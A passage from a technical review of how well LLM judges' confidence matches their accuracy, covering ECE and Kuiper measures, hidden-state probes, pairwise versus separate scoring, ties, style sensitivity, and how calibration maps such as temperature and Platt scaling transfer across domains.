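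If they did use this rule, it inflates the ECE. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time in each order, independently, and always states 0.7. Its confidence is calibrated in each order, but it is right in both orders only 49% of the time, which looks like overconfidence of 0.21. Averaging the judge's confidence in the same answer over both orders would remove much of this gap, since the average would be near 0.5 when the judge contradicts itself.

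The choice of pairs also affects how well calibrated a judge appears. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question several times, then made pairs from its answers to the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. When GPT-4o judges these pairs, it is therefore judging answers to questions on which it is unreliable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on these pairs but 44.8% on pairs made in the same way from its own answers. A judge whose confidence doesn't reflect this selection will look overconfident, even if it is well calibrated on ordinary questions.

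The third factor is the prompt, which asks for the verdict first, then the confidence, then an explanation, so a model that doesn't reason beforehand gives both before writing any analysis. Radharapu and colleagues had their judges reason first and express any doubts, and used a larger, 620-pair version of JudgeBench. Their Llama 70B judge was right 64% of the time with an ECE of 0.145, compared with 42% and 0.474 for the similar model in the table. If both judges were overconfident at every confidence level, about two thirds of the difference in ECE comes from higher accuracy and one third from lower stated confidence.

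### A score for confident verdicts, and an ensemble

Tian and colleagues argue that ECE says too little about the verdicts that a system would accept or discard automatically. Their TH-Score uses only verdicts with confidence above 90% or below 10%:

TH = (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) × percentage of verdicts in those ranges.

For GPT-4.1, 38% of verdicts fell in these ranges and 83.5% of those were right, so the formula gives a score of 15.1. The published score is 7.55, and the other published scores are also about half of what the formula gives. Mistral-Nemo's score is negative because 89% of its verdicts fell in these ranges and only a fifth of those were right.

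The TH-Score is useful for finding judges that are often confident and usually right, but it doesn't measure calibration. A judge gets the same score whether it states 91% or 99% for its confident verdicts, and a judge that never goes above 90% or below 10% gets zero even if its probabilities are accurate.

Their remedy for overconfidence is an ensemble. Several judges each give a verdict, a confidence and an explanation, and another model, the "fuser", reads these and decides. With Qwen3-235B as the fuser, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 86.3% and ECE fell from 0.118 to 0.064. A weighted vote without a fuser reached 81.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.085, so much of the gain comes from using several judges. The choice of fuser also matters a great deal. DeepSeek-R1 had a higher ECE as a fuser than alone (0.214 instead of 0.121), and GPT-4o's ECE also rose, from 0.39 to 0.44.

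### Reading confidence from hidden states

Radharapu and colleagues tried to get a better confidence value from a single run. Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token it processes. The researchers used a *linear probe*, a simple formula that predicts something from those numbers, in this case whether the judge's verdict is right.

To train the probe, the researchers ran each judge on 4,000 labelled pairs and marked every verdict as right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0). They took the hidden state h of the last token from a layer near the middle of the model and fitted weights w and a constant b so that

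ŷ = w · h + b

came as close as possible to y. The training loss was the Brier score. For a new verdict, the confidence is ŷ, cut off at 0 and 1. The judge itself stays unchanged, and the extra computation is tiny compared with running it ten times. But the method needs access to the hidden states, which rules out most commercial models, and retraining the judge may mean retraining the probe.

The training pairs came from the Preference Proxy Evaluation (PPE) dataset. Its PPE Correctness part pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, and its PPE Preference part contains human choices between chatbot answers. The researchers tested the probes on other PPE pairs and on two benchmarks they had not used for training, JudgeBench and RewardBench. RewardBench's comparisons are mostly easier.

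### The Kuiper statistic

Their main measure is the Kuiper statistic, which *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) proposed as an alternative to binned measures such as ECE.

The ten invented judgments in the first section illustrate how the Kuiper statistic is calculated. It uses a running total of label minus probability, from the lowest stated probability to the highest, with judgments at the same probability added as a group. The one answer at 0.2 was wrong, so the total is −0.2. Two of the four answers at 0.7 were correct, which adds 2 − 2.8 = −0.8, and four of the five at 0.9 were correct, which adds 4 − 4.5 = −0.5. Dividing the running totals by ten gives −0.02, −0.10 and −0.15. The Kuiper statistic is the highest value minus the lowest, counting the starting point of 0, so here it is 0.15.

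The Kuiper statistic equals the ECE here because the judge is overconfident at every level. The two measures differ when the judge is overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others. Suppose half of the verdicts have a confidence of 0.6 and are right 70% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.9 and are right 80% of the time. The running total rises to 0.05 and falls back to 0, so the Kuiper statistic is 0.05, while the ECE is 0.10.

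Chance errors also cancel in the Kuiper statistic, whereas ECE adds up every gap regardless of its direction. This helps explain why the Kuiper statistic needs fewer observations to give a trustworthy result, which *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) stresses as an advantage. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that having no bins to choose also helps if regulators use the measure to check compliance.

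Radharapu and colleagues multiply each difference by the stated confidence, so that errors in confident verdicts count more. In the example, this changes the result from 0.15 to 0.105, or to 0.14 with the weights rescaled to average 1. Their published values are often slightly above the ECE, which suggests that they rescaled the weights.

### How well the probe did

For the Llama 70B judge, the Kuiper values were as follows (lower is better):

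| Test pairs | Accuracy | Verbalized | Majority of ten runs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 60–75%, by subset | 0.135 | 0.215 | 0.017 |
| PPE Preference | 66% | 0.123 | 0.234 | 0.040 |
| JudgeBench | 64% | 0.152 | 0.238 | 0.062 |
| RewardBench | 89% | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.065 |

The probe was far better on the first three sets and worse on RewardBench. The other judges showed much the same pattern, except that on PPE Preference the majority of ten runs did slightly better than the probe for both Qwen judges. Agreement among runs overstated the Llama judges' accuracy and understated that of the Qwen judges. On mathematics, Qwen 32B was right 96% of the time, but its agreement among runs had an ECE of about 0.29.

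The comparison is not quite fair to verbalized confidence, because the probe was trained on 4,000 labelled verdicts while the verbalized numbers were not recalibrated. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared probes with confidence taken from a model's output, both before and after Platt scaling. Scaling closed most of the gap in ECE. The linear probe still had the best Brier score, but only slightly, at 0.184 against 0.187.

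The AUROC results also suggest that most of the probe's advantage could come from correcting the general level of confidence. On JudgeBench, the probe for Llama 70B cut the ECE from 0.145 to 0.077 but separated right from wrong verdicts hardly better than verbalized confidence did (AUROC 0.581 against 0.580). For the 8B Llama judge, the probe's AUROC was 0.524, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) warns that a probe this close to chance gets a low ECE trivially.

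*CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) gives an extreme example, a small open model that picks the answer whose numerical representation best fits the question. It was right on 47.5% of JudgeBench pairs, no better than guessing, and had an ECE of 0.354. Temperature scaling with T = 20.1, which turns a stated 99% into about 56%, reduced the ECE to 0.062. That is lower than the probe's ECE for Llama 70B, but scaling did not improve the judge's accuracy. When the model deferred to a stronger judge on uncertain cases, it had to defer on 98% of all cases to keep the stronger judge's accuracy.

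### How an easy benchmark hides overconfidence

RewardBench shows how much apparent calibration depends on benchmark difficulty. A judge that states 0.9 confidence in every verdict would have an ECE of 0.01 on a benchmark where it is right 89% of the time, and 0.26 on one where it is right 64% of the time.

The J1 version of Llama 8B, a model fine-tuned for judging, comes close to this. On RewardBench, its verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.007, the best result in the whole comparison, and its accuracy was 84%. On JudgeBench, its ECE was 0.263 and its accuracy was 55%. If it was overconfident throughout on JudgeBench, its average confidence there was about 0.81, hardly below the 0.84 or so on RewardBench. Its good result on RewardBench is therefore mostly a coincidence, because its usual level of confidence happened to match the difficulty of that test.

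The probes, by contrast, were underconfident on RewardBench. They had learned from pairs that the judges got right about two thirds of the time. But they did adjust somewhat. A constant confidence of 0.66, about Llama 70B's accuracy on PPE, would have had an ECE of 0.23 on RewardBench, compared with 0.067 for the probe. On JudgeBench, the same constant would have had a lower ECE than the probe, about 0.02, because the judge's accuracy there happened to be almost the same as on the probe's training data.

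Radharapu and colleagues describe the probe's caution as an advantage where false positives are especially harmful. That is reasonable, but the caution depends on the training loss. When they trained a probe for Llama 70B with log loss instead of the Brier score, its Kuiper value fell from 0.117 to 0.037 on RewardBench but rose from 0.055 to 0.190 on JudgeBench. (These Brier-trained values come from separate runs, so they differ from those in the table.) One variant of log loss did well on both benchmarks for Llama 70B, with Kuiper values of 0.035 and 0.074, but for the other two models they tried, it was worse than the Brier score on every benchmark except RewardBench.

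A result on one benchmark can't show that a judge is calibrated in general. Testing whether the judge's confidence falls when its accuracy does requires at least two benchmarks of different difficulty.

### Grading students' answers

Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy also matters to teachers who want it to grade the clear cases and leave the rest to them. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, tested seven open models on about 22,800 student answers in chemistry, general science and electronics. Each model read a question, a student's answer and one item from the grading rubric, and decided whether the answer met that item.

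Averaged over models and datasets, the ECE was 0.166 for self-reported confidence, 0.229 for agreement among five runs and 0.235 for token probability. All five runs agreed in 89.5% of cases, giving a confidence of 1.0, but the graders were right only about three quarters of the time. As on JudgeBench, asking the model for its confidence took less compute and gave better calibration than running it repeatedly.

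The graders stated their confidence from 1 to 10, and Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues converted it to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 9. An 8 became 0.78, whereas dividing by 10 would have given 0.80. Their conversion slightly favours self-reported confidence, because the graders were overconfident and it gives a lower value than dividing by 10 for every rating except 10. For the high ratings that graders mostly gave, the difference is only one to three points, which is too small to explain the gap between the methods.

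Larger models were better calibrated on average, with an ECE of 0.142 against 0.197 for self-reported confidence. More reasoning had no consistent effect. The reasoning version of Qwen3-80B was better calibrated than the ordinary version on long chemistry answers but worse on the two sets of short answers.

Even the best grader, GPT-OSS-120B (average ECE 0.100), gave confidence scores that were little more informative than its overall accuracy. Its Brier scores on the three datasets were 0.182, 0.162 and 0.196, compared with 0.187, 0.165 and 0.191 for using its overall accuracy as the confidence in every case. With a tolerated error rate of 5%, the best runs could grade only 11% to 20% of cases automatically.

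### Newer judges

These studies mostly used models from 2024 and 2025. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) included newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges decided whether a text was faithful to its source and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. With a plain prompt, the average calibration error was 0.110 for the five newer models and 0.113 for the five older ones. GPT-5.4 had a higher error (0.127) than GPT-4o (0.080). ffrench-Constant and colleagues likewise found that newer models aren't always better calibrated when they answer questions themselves.

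Changing the prompt made more difference than using a newer model. Telling the judge that it had been consistently overconfident lowered the error by an average of 0.036 for the newer models and 0.045 for the older ones. Having the judge argue both sides before deciding had almost no effect on calibration. The warning works by making the judge less confident, so it could increase the error on an easy benchmark, where high confidence is accurate.

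None of these studies tested today's leading models, so the exact error rates are out of date. But the effect of difficulty follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any judge whose confidence stays the same while its accuracy changes.

### What marking verdicts leaves out

Radharapu and colleagues used a different answer format for each model family. The Llama judges named the better answer, the Qwen judges scored both, and the GPT-OSS judge chose among five verdicts. Any difference between the Qwen and GPT-OSS results could come from the format or from the model, so the study can't show which format gives better-calibrated judges. Testing that would require the same model to judge the same answers in each format.

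The researchers also marked all three formats by whether the answer the judge favored had the better label. Scores of 9 and 8.5 therefore count the same as scores of 9 and 2, and a slight preference counts the same as a strong one. A confidence of 0.8 can be perfectly calibrated as the chance that the higher-scoring answer is better, even if the scores are far from those human graders would give. Testing the scores requires human ratings, which these benchmarks don't have.

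## Matched comparisons: the same answers judged in different formats

Several studies keep the judge and the answers fixed and change only the format of the judgment. Most measure how often the judge finds the better answer, and few measure calibration. Much of this work concerns *best-of-n selection*, in which a system writes several answers to a prompt and keeps the one the judge rates highest.

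### Why a judge can agree overall and still pick badly

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested best-of-four selection on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. For each prompt, three answers came from a 70B Llama model and one from a 405B version. GPT-5 scored each answer on its own, from 0 to 100. The dataset also included a reference score between 0 and 1 for each answer.

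Across all answers, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. But a judge can get a high correlation without distinguishing between answers to the same prompt. If all four answers to a hard prompt are poor and all four answers to an easy one are good, the judge only needs to score the first group low and the second group high. Landesberg removed this effect by subtracting each prompt's average from its scores, and the correlation fell to 0.27.

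Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The overall correlation is therefore

r = √(0.74 × 0.81) × r_between + √(0.26 × 0.19) × r_within.

With r = 0.47 and r_within = 0.27, the between-prompt term is 0.41 and the within-prompt term is 0.06, which implies a correlation of about 0.53 between the prompt averages. Nearly seven eighths of the overall correlation comes from agreement about which prompts have higher average scores, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt.

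Landesberg measures the quality of the choices by *recovery*, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best answer − random pick),

where each term is an average reference score. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. If the best of four answers is worth 0.90 and a random one 0.74, a recovery of 21% means that the judge's pick is worth about 0.77.

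Stronger judges can do much better. On a 500-prompt sample, GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, and a recovery of 69.4%. The other four judges had recoveries between 18.6% and 47.7%. All five agreed less with the reference within prompts than overall.

Recalibrating the scores with isotonic regression raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average across the five judges, but recovery fell by 0.3 points. One would not expect recovery to improve, because isotonic regression preserves the order of the scores.

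### What happens to ties when the judge compares directly

GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on its 0–100 scale, and two answers to the same prompt got identical scores 66.5% of the time. Landesberg therefore had it directly compare 7,000 pairs of answers that it had also scored individually.

| Format | Ties | Right when not tied | Right, ties counted half | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
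| Separate scores, 0–100 | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 pairs, the two answers got equal scores when judged separately, although the reference preferred one. Direct comparison picked one in 97.9% of these pairs, with 78.5% accuracy. Across the comparisons, accuracy was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart, so the choices weren't just forced guesses.

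The size of the gain depends on the setup. Picking the better of two answers is easier than picking the best of four, and 500 of the pairs were easy controls that paired a normal answer with a deliberately unhelpful one. Adding the unhelpful answers to the main benchmark raises the same judge's recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. But both formats used the same control pairs, so the controls don't explain the difference between them.

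The instructions also differed. The comparison prompt allowed ties only if the answers were "truly indistinguishable", while the scoring prompt did not discourage equal scores. Landesberg did not check the reference scores against new human choices, so "right" means agreement with those scores.

Landesberg attributes much of the problem to rounding, but other results in the same study make this doubtful. In a simulation with fixed noise, rounding scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. On 500 real prompts, averaging five scores per answer cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, yet accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Finer scores broke most of the ties without adding much information. Seeing both answers together seems to help the judge notice differences it misses when reading them separately.

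### Fewer ties or fewer wrong decisions

*PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect on a task where the answers differ in one planned error. The benchmark has 403 pairs of answers to users with a long conversation history. One answer in each pair uses the history properly. The other makes an error such as ignoring a preference that still applies or following one that the user has since changed.

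Five LLM judges rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how appropriately it used the history. On average, the correct answer got the higher score in 63.0% of pairs, and the scores were equal in 35.9%. When the judges saw both answers together, they chose the correct one 89.0% of the time, averaged over the two orders. They chose the same answer in both orders in 90.5% of pairs.

The comparison of 63.0% with 89.0% exaggerates the advantage of pairing, because it counts every tied score as a failure. Breaking ties at random would give separate scoring about 81%. The two protocols also differ in how often they are wrong. Assuming that the judges always chose one answer, the published averages imply the following:

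| Protocol | Right | Undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 63.0% | 35.9% (equal scores) | 1.1% |
| Comparison in both orders | about 84% | 9.5% (choice depends on order) | about 6% |

A system that must pick one answer would do better with direct comparison. If it can send undecided cases to a person, separate scoring makes far fewer mistakes but leaves nearly four times as many cases to review. This advantage in accuracy may not carry over to other tasks. In Landesberg's data, separate scores were wrong more often than direct comparisons even when the scores weren't tied.

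Direct comparison is also an easier task. When two answers are identical except for one error, the judge can locate the error by seeing where they differ. Liu and colleagues caution that a judge that succeeds at this may still be unable to assess a single answer. Kimi K2.5, the judge with the highest published detection rate, recognised 66.5% of the errors and wrongly flagged 24.6% of the correct answers when asked to classify single answers as using the history correctly, too little or too much.

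The tie rate also depends on how ties are counted. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had four models compare passages retrieved for search queries, and counted a pair as tied if swapping the order changed the verdict. Tie rates ranged from about 24% to over 45%, and would have appeared far lower if each pair had been judged in only one order.

### More possible scores, but not many more used

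A finer scale reduces ties, but by much less than its number of values suggests. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges assess the same 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts in five formats. The table shows results for four of the formats, as ranges across the judges. The last column shows how often the top-scored answer was also the best, or tied for best, according to GPT-4's existing scores. Choosing an answer at random would achieve this 36% of the time.

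| Format | Two random answers tie | First place tied within a prompt | Top pick matches the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50–58% | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1 to 5 | 24–30% | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0 to 100 | 10–14% | 40–47% | 54–62% |
| Tournament of direct comparisons | 4–7% | 4–10% | 38–54% |

A scale with ten equally common values would have a tie rate of 10%. The 0–100 scale had the tie rate of a scale with only 7 to 10 equally common values, and the 1–5 scale that of one with 3 to 4. The judges used at most 37 of the 101 possible scores, and between 75% and almost 100% of their scores were multiples of five.

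The tournament had the fewest ties but wasn't the most accurate format for picking the best answer. One reason is position bias, because each pair ran in only one order and the first answer listed for a prompt was always shown first. Among prompts with four answers, one judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ranked the last-listed answer highest 44.6% of the time, and another, Nemotron, ranked the first-listed answer highest 67.5% of the time. Without position bias, both figures would be about 25%. The reference may also favour separate scoring, since GPT-4's scores are ratings of answers.

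These differences had little visible effect on training. Gondara and colleagues fine-tuned small models on the answers that one judge selected in each format, then compared the resulting models using four other judges. No format beat another according to more than one of these judges. The experiment could miss differences smaller than about three to five percentage points, so it doesn't show that the formats are equally good.

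### When pairing picks worse

Landesberg's results for best-of-four selection are also mixed. On 3,741 prompts with some direct comparisons between answers, combining those comparisons into a ranking raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%. But almost none of these prompts had all six possible comparisons among the four answers, so Landesberg calls the result exploratory.

In a stricter test that ran all six pairwise comparisons among four answers on new samples, direct comparison did worse than separate scoring. Recovery was 12.3% with direct comparison and 26.2% with separate scoring for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and 68.6% and 79.8% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. Direct comparison also used at least twice as many tokens. The differences are uncertain because there were so few prompts. GPT-5's 79.8% with separate scoring is also far above its 21.0% in the main benchmark. Still, the test shows that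 a large gain on pairs doesn't necessarily carry over to a choice among four answers.

*PRISM* (2026) found a clearer disadvantage for pairing on the summaries of 100 documents. Its judge was Jev, a typed decision model. Each summary's pairwise score was its average probability of beating the other summaries of the same document. Pairwise scores had a rank correlation with the reference 0.077 lower than separate scores did when Jev judged each pair in one order, and 0.052 lower (95% interval 0.026 to 0.078) when both orders were averaged. Position bias therefore explains only part of the loss. Jev's separate scores can take many values, so pairing had fewer ties to remove.

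### Attractive features that shouldn't count

Direct comparison also makes a judge more sensitive to style. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested this with answers to MT-Bench, a set of two-turn chatbot questions. They first recorded which answer in each pair a judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to keep its facts and mistakes unchanged. The judge then assessed the pair again, and a flip means that the rewritten answer won.

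Averaged over four open-weight judges, rewriting flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of preferences based on separate scores from 1 to 7. All three kinds of rewriting had nearly the same effect. The pairwise verdicts combined both answer orders, so simple position bias is an unlikely explanation.

A flip isn't necessarily an error, because the judge's first choice may have been wrong and some people may prefer a more assertive answer. Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with formatting instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. When both answers followed all the instructions and differed only in style, the correct result was a tie. Separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of these cases, while pairwise verdicts tied in only 2% to 7%.

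Coarse scores alone don't explain this stability. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would never flip, but it also couldn't identify the better answer. When one answer broke some of the instructions and was rewritten in an assertive tone, separate scores still identified the better answer about as often as before, while pairwise verdicts became much less accurate. Separate scoring therefore still detected the broken instructions and was less affected by the tone.

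These results are compatible with Landesberg's, because a judge that notices small differences will pick up real ones that separate scores don't show, and irrelevant ones too. Suppose a judge's impressions of two answers are 7.2 and 7.0, and rewriting the second in an assertive tone adds 0.3. A direct comparison favours the first answer before the rewrite and the second after it. Scores rounded to whole numbers are tied both times, so they reflect neither the real difference nor the change in style.

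Which effect is larger depends on the answers being judged. Landesberg used answers as the models wrote them, while Tripathi and colleagues deliberately changed the style of the losing answer. The second setup is closer to training, where a model can learn whichever style the judge rewards. However, Tripathi and colleagues used Llama and Qwen judges with at most 72 billion parameters, and no similar test covers the current leading models.

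### Does the format change calibration?

None of the results so far measures calibration, but Landesberg tested it for pairwise judging by comparing two sources of confidence on 490 pairs. With one prompt, the judge gave the probability that answer A was better. With the other, the judge chose an answer, and Landesberg took the confidence from the token probabilities of `A` and `B`.

| Range of probability for A | Written probability: stated / A won | Token probability: stated / A won |
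|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 0.17 / 0.12 | 0.03 / 0.31 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.57 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 / 0.53 | 0.50 / 0.38 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 / 0.46 | 0.69 / 0.36 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.88 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.61 |

The average gap was 0.12 for written probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. Unlike ECE, this average gives every row the same weight. Most token probabilities fell in the first and last rows, where the gaps were 0.28 and 0.37, so their ECE was probably higher than 0.27.

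The written probabilities were also out of order, since A won less often at a stated 0.69 than at 0.43. No increasing map can correct this, and isotonic regression would only merge the affected values. With only 490 pairs, though, the reversal could be due to chance.

Even within pairwise judging, the format that gives the best accuracy may not give the best probabilities. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared answer scales with GPT-4o on MT-Bench. The most accurate setup had two options and written reasoning. A five-point scale without reasoning was less accurate, but its mean squared error was 31% lower.

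Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, come closer to isolating the effect of format on calibration. They used typed decision models to judge whether answers met the items of a grading rubric. On 819 judgments of students' chemistry answers, Jev got the same items both as a yes-or-no question, for which it returned the probability of yes, and as a choice between "met", "unmet" and "cannot assess".

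Jev was almost equally accurate with the two forms, at 80.1% and 81.0%, but its ECE was 0.056 for the yes-or-no question and 0.096 for the choice. On all 8,392 chemistry judgments, the ECEs were 0.062 and 0.089. Changing the form of the question therefore changed Jev's calibration while its verdicts stayed nearly the same. The effect wasn't general, since Jev's ECEs on answers to health questions were 0.070 and 0.073, and those of Perplexity's Decider, the other model in the study, differed by less than 0.01 on both tasks.

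Rao and Callison-Burch also compared two forms of ordinal rating, but did not measure calibration. In the first form, Jev chose a level. The second used an average level computed from probabilities for the separate level descriptions. On three-level ratings of chatbot replies, the first form matched the human label in 56.2% of cases and the second in 66.7%. Most of this difference came from the probabilities rather than the averaging, since taking the most probable level in the second form still gave 64.6%.

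The researchers measured how well Jev's confidence separated right from wrong verdicts on the seven ordinal datasets. When Jev chose a level, the AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.70 on six of them and 0.49, no better than chance, on learners' essays. The researchers computed ECE only for the two yes-or-no datasets, so we can't tell from the study whether Jev's ordinal ratings are better or worse calibrated than its yes-or-no answers. They also didn't ask the ordinary LLM judges for their confidence.

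### Can a calibration map carry over to another format?

Jev's two forms of the chemistry question predict the same event, so one could test this by fitting a map to the yes-or-no probabilities and applying it unchanged to the probabilities from the choice. Rao and Callison-Burch did not fit a map, but the different ECEs suggest that the two forms need different corrections.

Converting ratings to preferences is harder. *TrustJudge* (2025) documents cases in which the answer that scored lower when rated separately wins the direct comparison. A map that gives equal scores a 50% chance of winning, and raises that chance as the score difference grows, can't reproduce such a preference, however well it is fitted. Calibrated correctness probabilities aren't enough to determine preferences either, because they don't specify how often both answers are correct.

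Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, do connect two formats, for documents found by a search engine. An LLM judge first scores the documents for each query in small groups, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the resulting preferences into one score θ per document. These scores put the documents for a query in order, but a score of 2 can mean a useful document for one query and a useless one for another. The judge therefore also answers five yes-or-no questions about each document, such as whether it directly answers the query. The probability of a yes to question c is

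P(yes) = σ(γ_c (τθ + α − β_c)).

The values γ_c and β_c describe the question and are the same for all queries. Each query has its own scale τ and shift α, determined by the yes-or-no answers for that query.

Using the preference scores directly as log-odds gave an ECE of 0.371 against the judge's own yes-or-no answers, and the fitted link reduced this to 0.017. That comparison is lenient because the link was fitted to those same answers, so human grades are a better test. The researchers combined the five probabilities into one relevance score and compared it with the share of 7,080 human grades that rated the document useful or better, which gave an ECE of 0.054.

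The fitted scales also show why a single map for all queries would fail. For most queries, τ was between 0.86 and 2.72, so for a question with γ_c = 1, a one-point lead in θ multiplies the odds of a yes by about 2.4 at the lower end and 15 at the upper end. Schmidt and colleagues solve this by collecting both formats for every query, so they don't test whether a map fitted in one format works in the other.

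None of the matched comparisons tests whether a calibration map fitted to one format works for another. Such a test would fit a map to a judge's output in one format, then apply it without refitting to the same judge's output in another, using new answers labeled for the second format's target. The evidence that a change of format requires a new map is therefore indirect. When the same judge evaluates the same answers in a different format, its ties and errors change, and sometimes its probabilities do too.

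## Correction experiments with correctness probabilities

Researchers test a calibration map by measuring its error on labelled judgments not used to fit it, from either the same domain (the same kind of task) or a new one. Within one domain, a single parameter can be enough. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) presents a small model trained to decide whether an answer agrees with a reference answer. The model's raw probabilities were already fairly accurate, and temperature scaling with T = 1.75 made them almost perfectly calibrated.

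A new domain is a harder test of a correction map. Suppose the arithmetic answers that a judge scores 0.9 are correct 80% of the time. A map fitted on arithmetic then changes every 0.9 to 0.8, even for program code, where answers scored 0.9 may be correct only 50% of the time.

### Thirteen judges in eight domains

Afrin and Shihab tested such transfers with 40 questions from each of eight domains: school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge, reading comprehension, two kinds of yes-or-no question, summarization, programming, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, wrote one answer per question. Each judge read the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and returned one number between 0 and 1.

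The main group was eight open judges with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters later scored the same answers. In each domain, 24 judgments were used to fit maps when the domain was the source and to test them when it was the new domain. The other 16 represented the few labels a developer might collect in a new domain.

Eight domains give 56 ordered pairs of source and new domain, so the eight main judges give 448 transfers. The later judges and a repetition with answers from Llama-3.2-1B bring the total to 1,176. These transfers reuse the same 320 questions, so they provide much less evidence than 1,176 independent transfers would.

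The labels also vary in quality. Unit tests or exact matches determine the labels in most domains, but for summaries and TruthfulQA the label depends on word overlap with a reference, and Qwen2.5-1.5B labeled the borderline cases. It labeled 65% of the summaries, and a strict overlap rule would have matched only 32.5% of the summary labels. The prompt also included only the first 300 characters of each answer, so a judge could miss the last line of a long calculation or program.

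### How well the maps transferred

The raw probabilities from the eight main judges had an average Brier score of 0.414, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by stating 0.5 for every answer. Log loss was at least 3.9, which means the judges were often nearly certain and wrong.

| Map | Labels used for the fit | Change in Brier score | Resulting Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
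| Platt scaling | 24 from the source | −0.052 | 0.362 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | 24 from the source | −0.078 | 0.336 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from the source | −0.147 | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | 168 from the seven other domains | −0.163 | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new domain | −0.136 | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new domain | −0.171 | 0.243 | 9% |

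The first and last rows, whose contrast Afrin and Shihab stress, differ in both the calibration map and the labels. Replacing Platt scaling with temperature scaling on the same source labels improves the Brier score by 0.095. Switching to labels from the new domain then improves it by only a further 0.024. With Platt scaling, the same change of labels improves the score more, by 0.084.

Platt scaling transfers badly because its shift is fitted to the share of correct answers in the source domain, which can differ in the new domain. In a fifth of the source fits, the slope was almost zero, so Platt scaling gave every answer nearly the same probability, roughly the source's share of correct answers. If that share is 90% in the source and 30% in the new domain, giving every answer a probability of 0.9 results in a Brier score of 0.6² + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.57 in the new domain. Temperature scaling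 has no shift, so at most it flattens every probability to 0.5, which gives a Brier score of 0.25.

Temperature scaling helped mainly by stopping these judges from being confidently wrong. The best result in the table, 0.243, is hardly better than what a constant prediction of 0.5 would score. A calibration map could not do much more with scores whose average AUROC was 0.61.

Platt scaling improved Brier scores overall when it was fitted on labels from the new domain, but not when it was fitted on source labels. The four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters had a raw Brier score of 0.299. Source labels raised it by 0.018 and made 55% of transfers worse, while 16 labels from the new domain lowered it to 0.181. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, source labels raised the score from 0.232 to 0.284, and 16 new labels lowered it to 0.180 without making any transfer worse. This last result rests on only eight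 fits, one per domain, because a map fitted in the new domain doesn't depend on the source.

The main ranking held when Llama-3.2-1B wrote the answers. Temperature scaling on 16 new labels lowered the Brier score by 0.155 and did harm in 5% of transfers, while Platt scaling on source labels lowered it by 0.058 and did harm in 24%. Temperature scaling on new labels also came first or tied for first under ten random splits of the questions.

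### Which map, and how many labels

Whether a shift is worth estimating depends on the number of labels and on how far the true share of correct answers, π, is from 0.5. If the raw scores carry no information about correctness, the best map is a constant equal to π. Estimating π from n labels adds π(1 − π)/n to the Brier score on average, while always stating 0.5 adds (π − 0.5)². With 16 labels, the estimate is better if π is below about 0.38 or above about 0.62. With 100 labels, it is better if π is below about 0.45 or above about 0.55.

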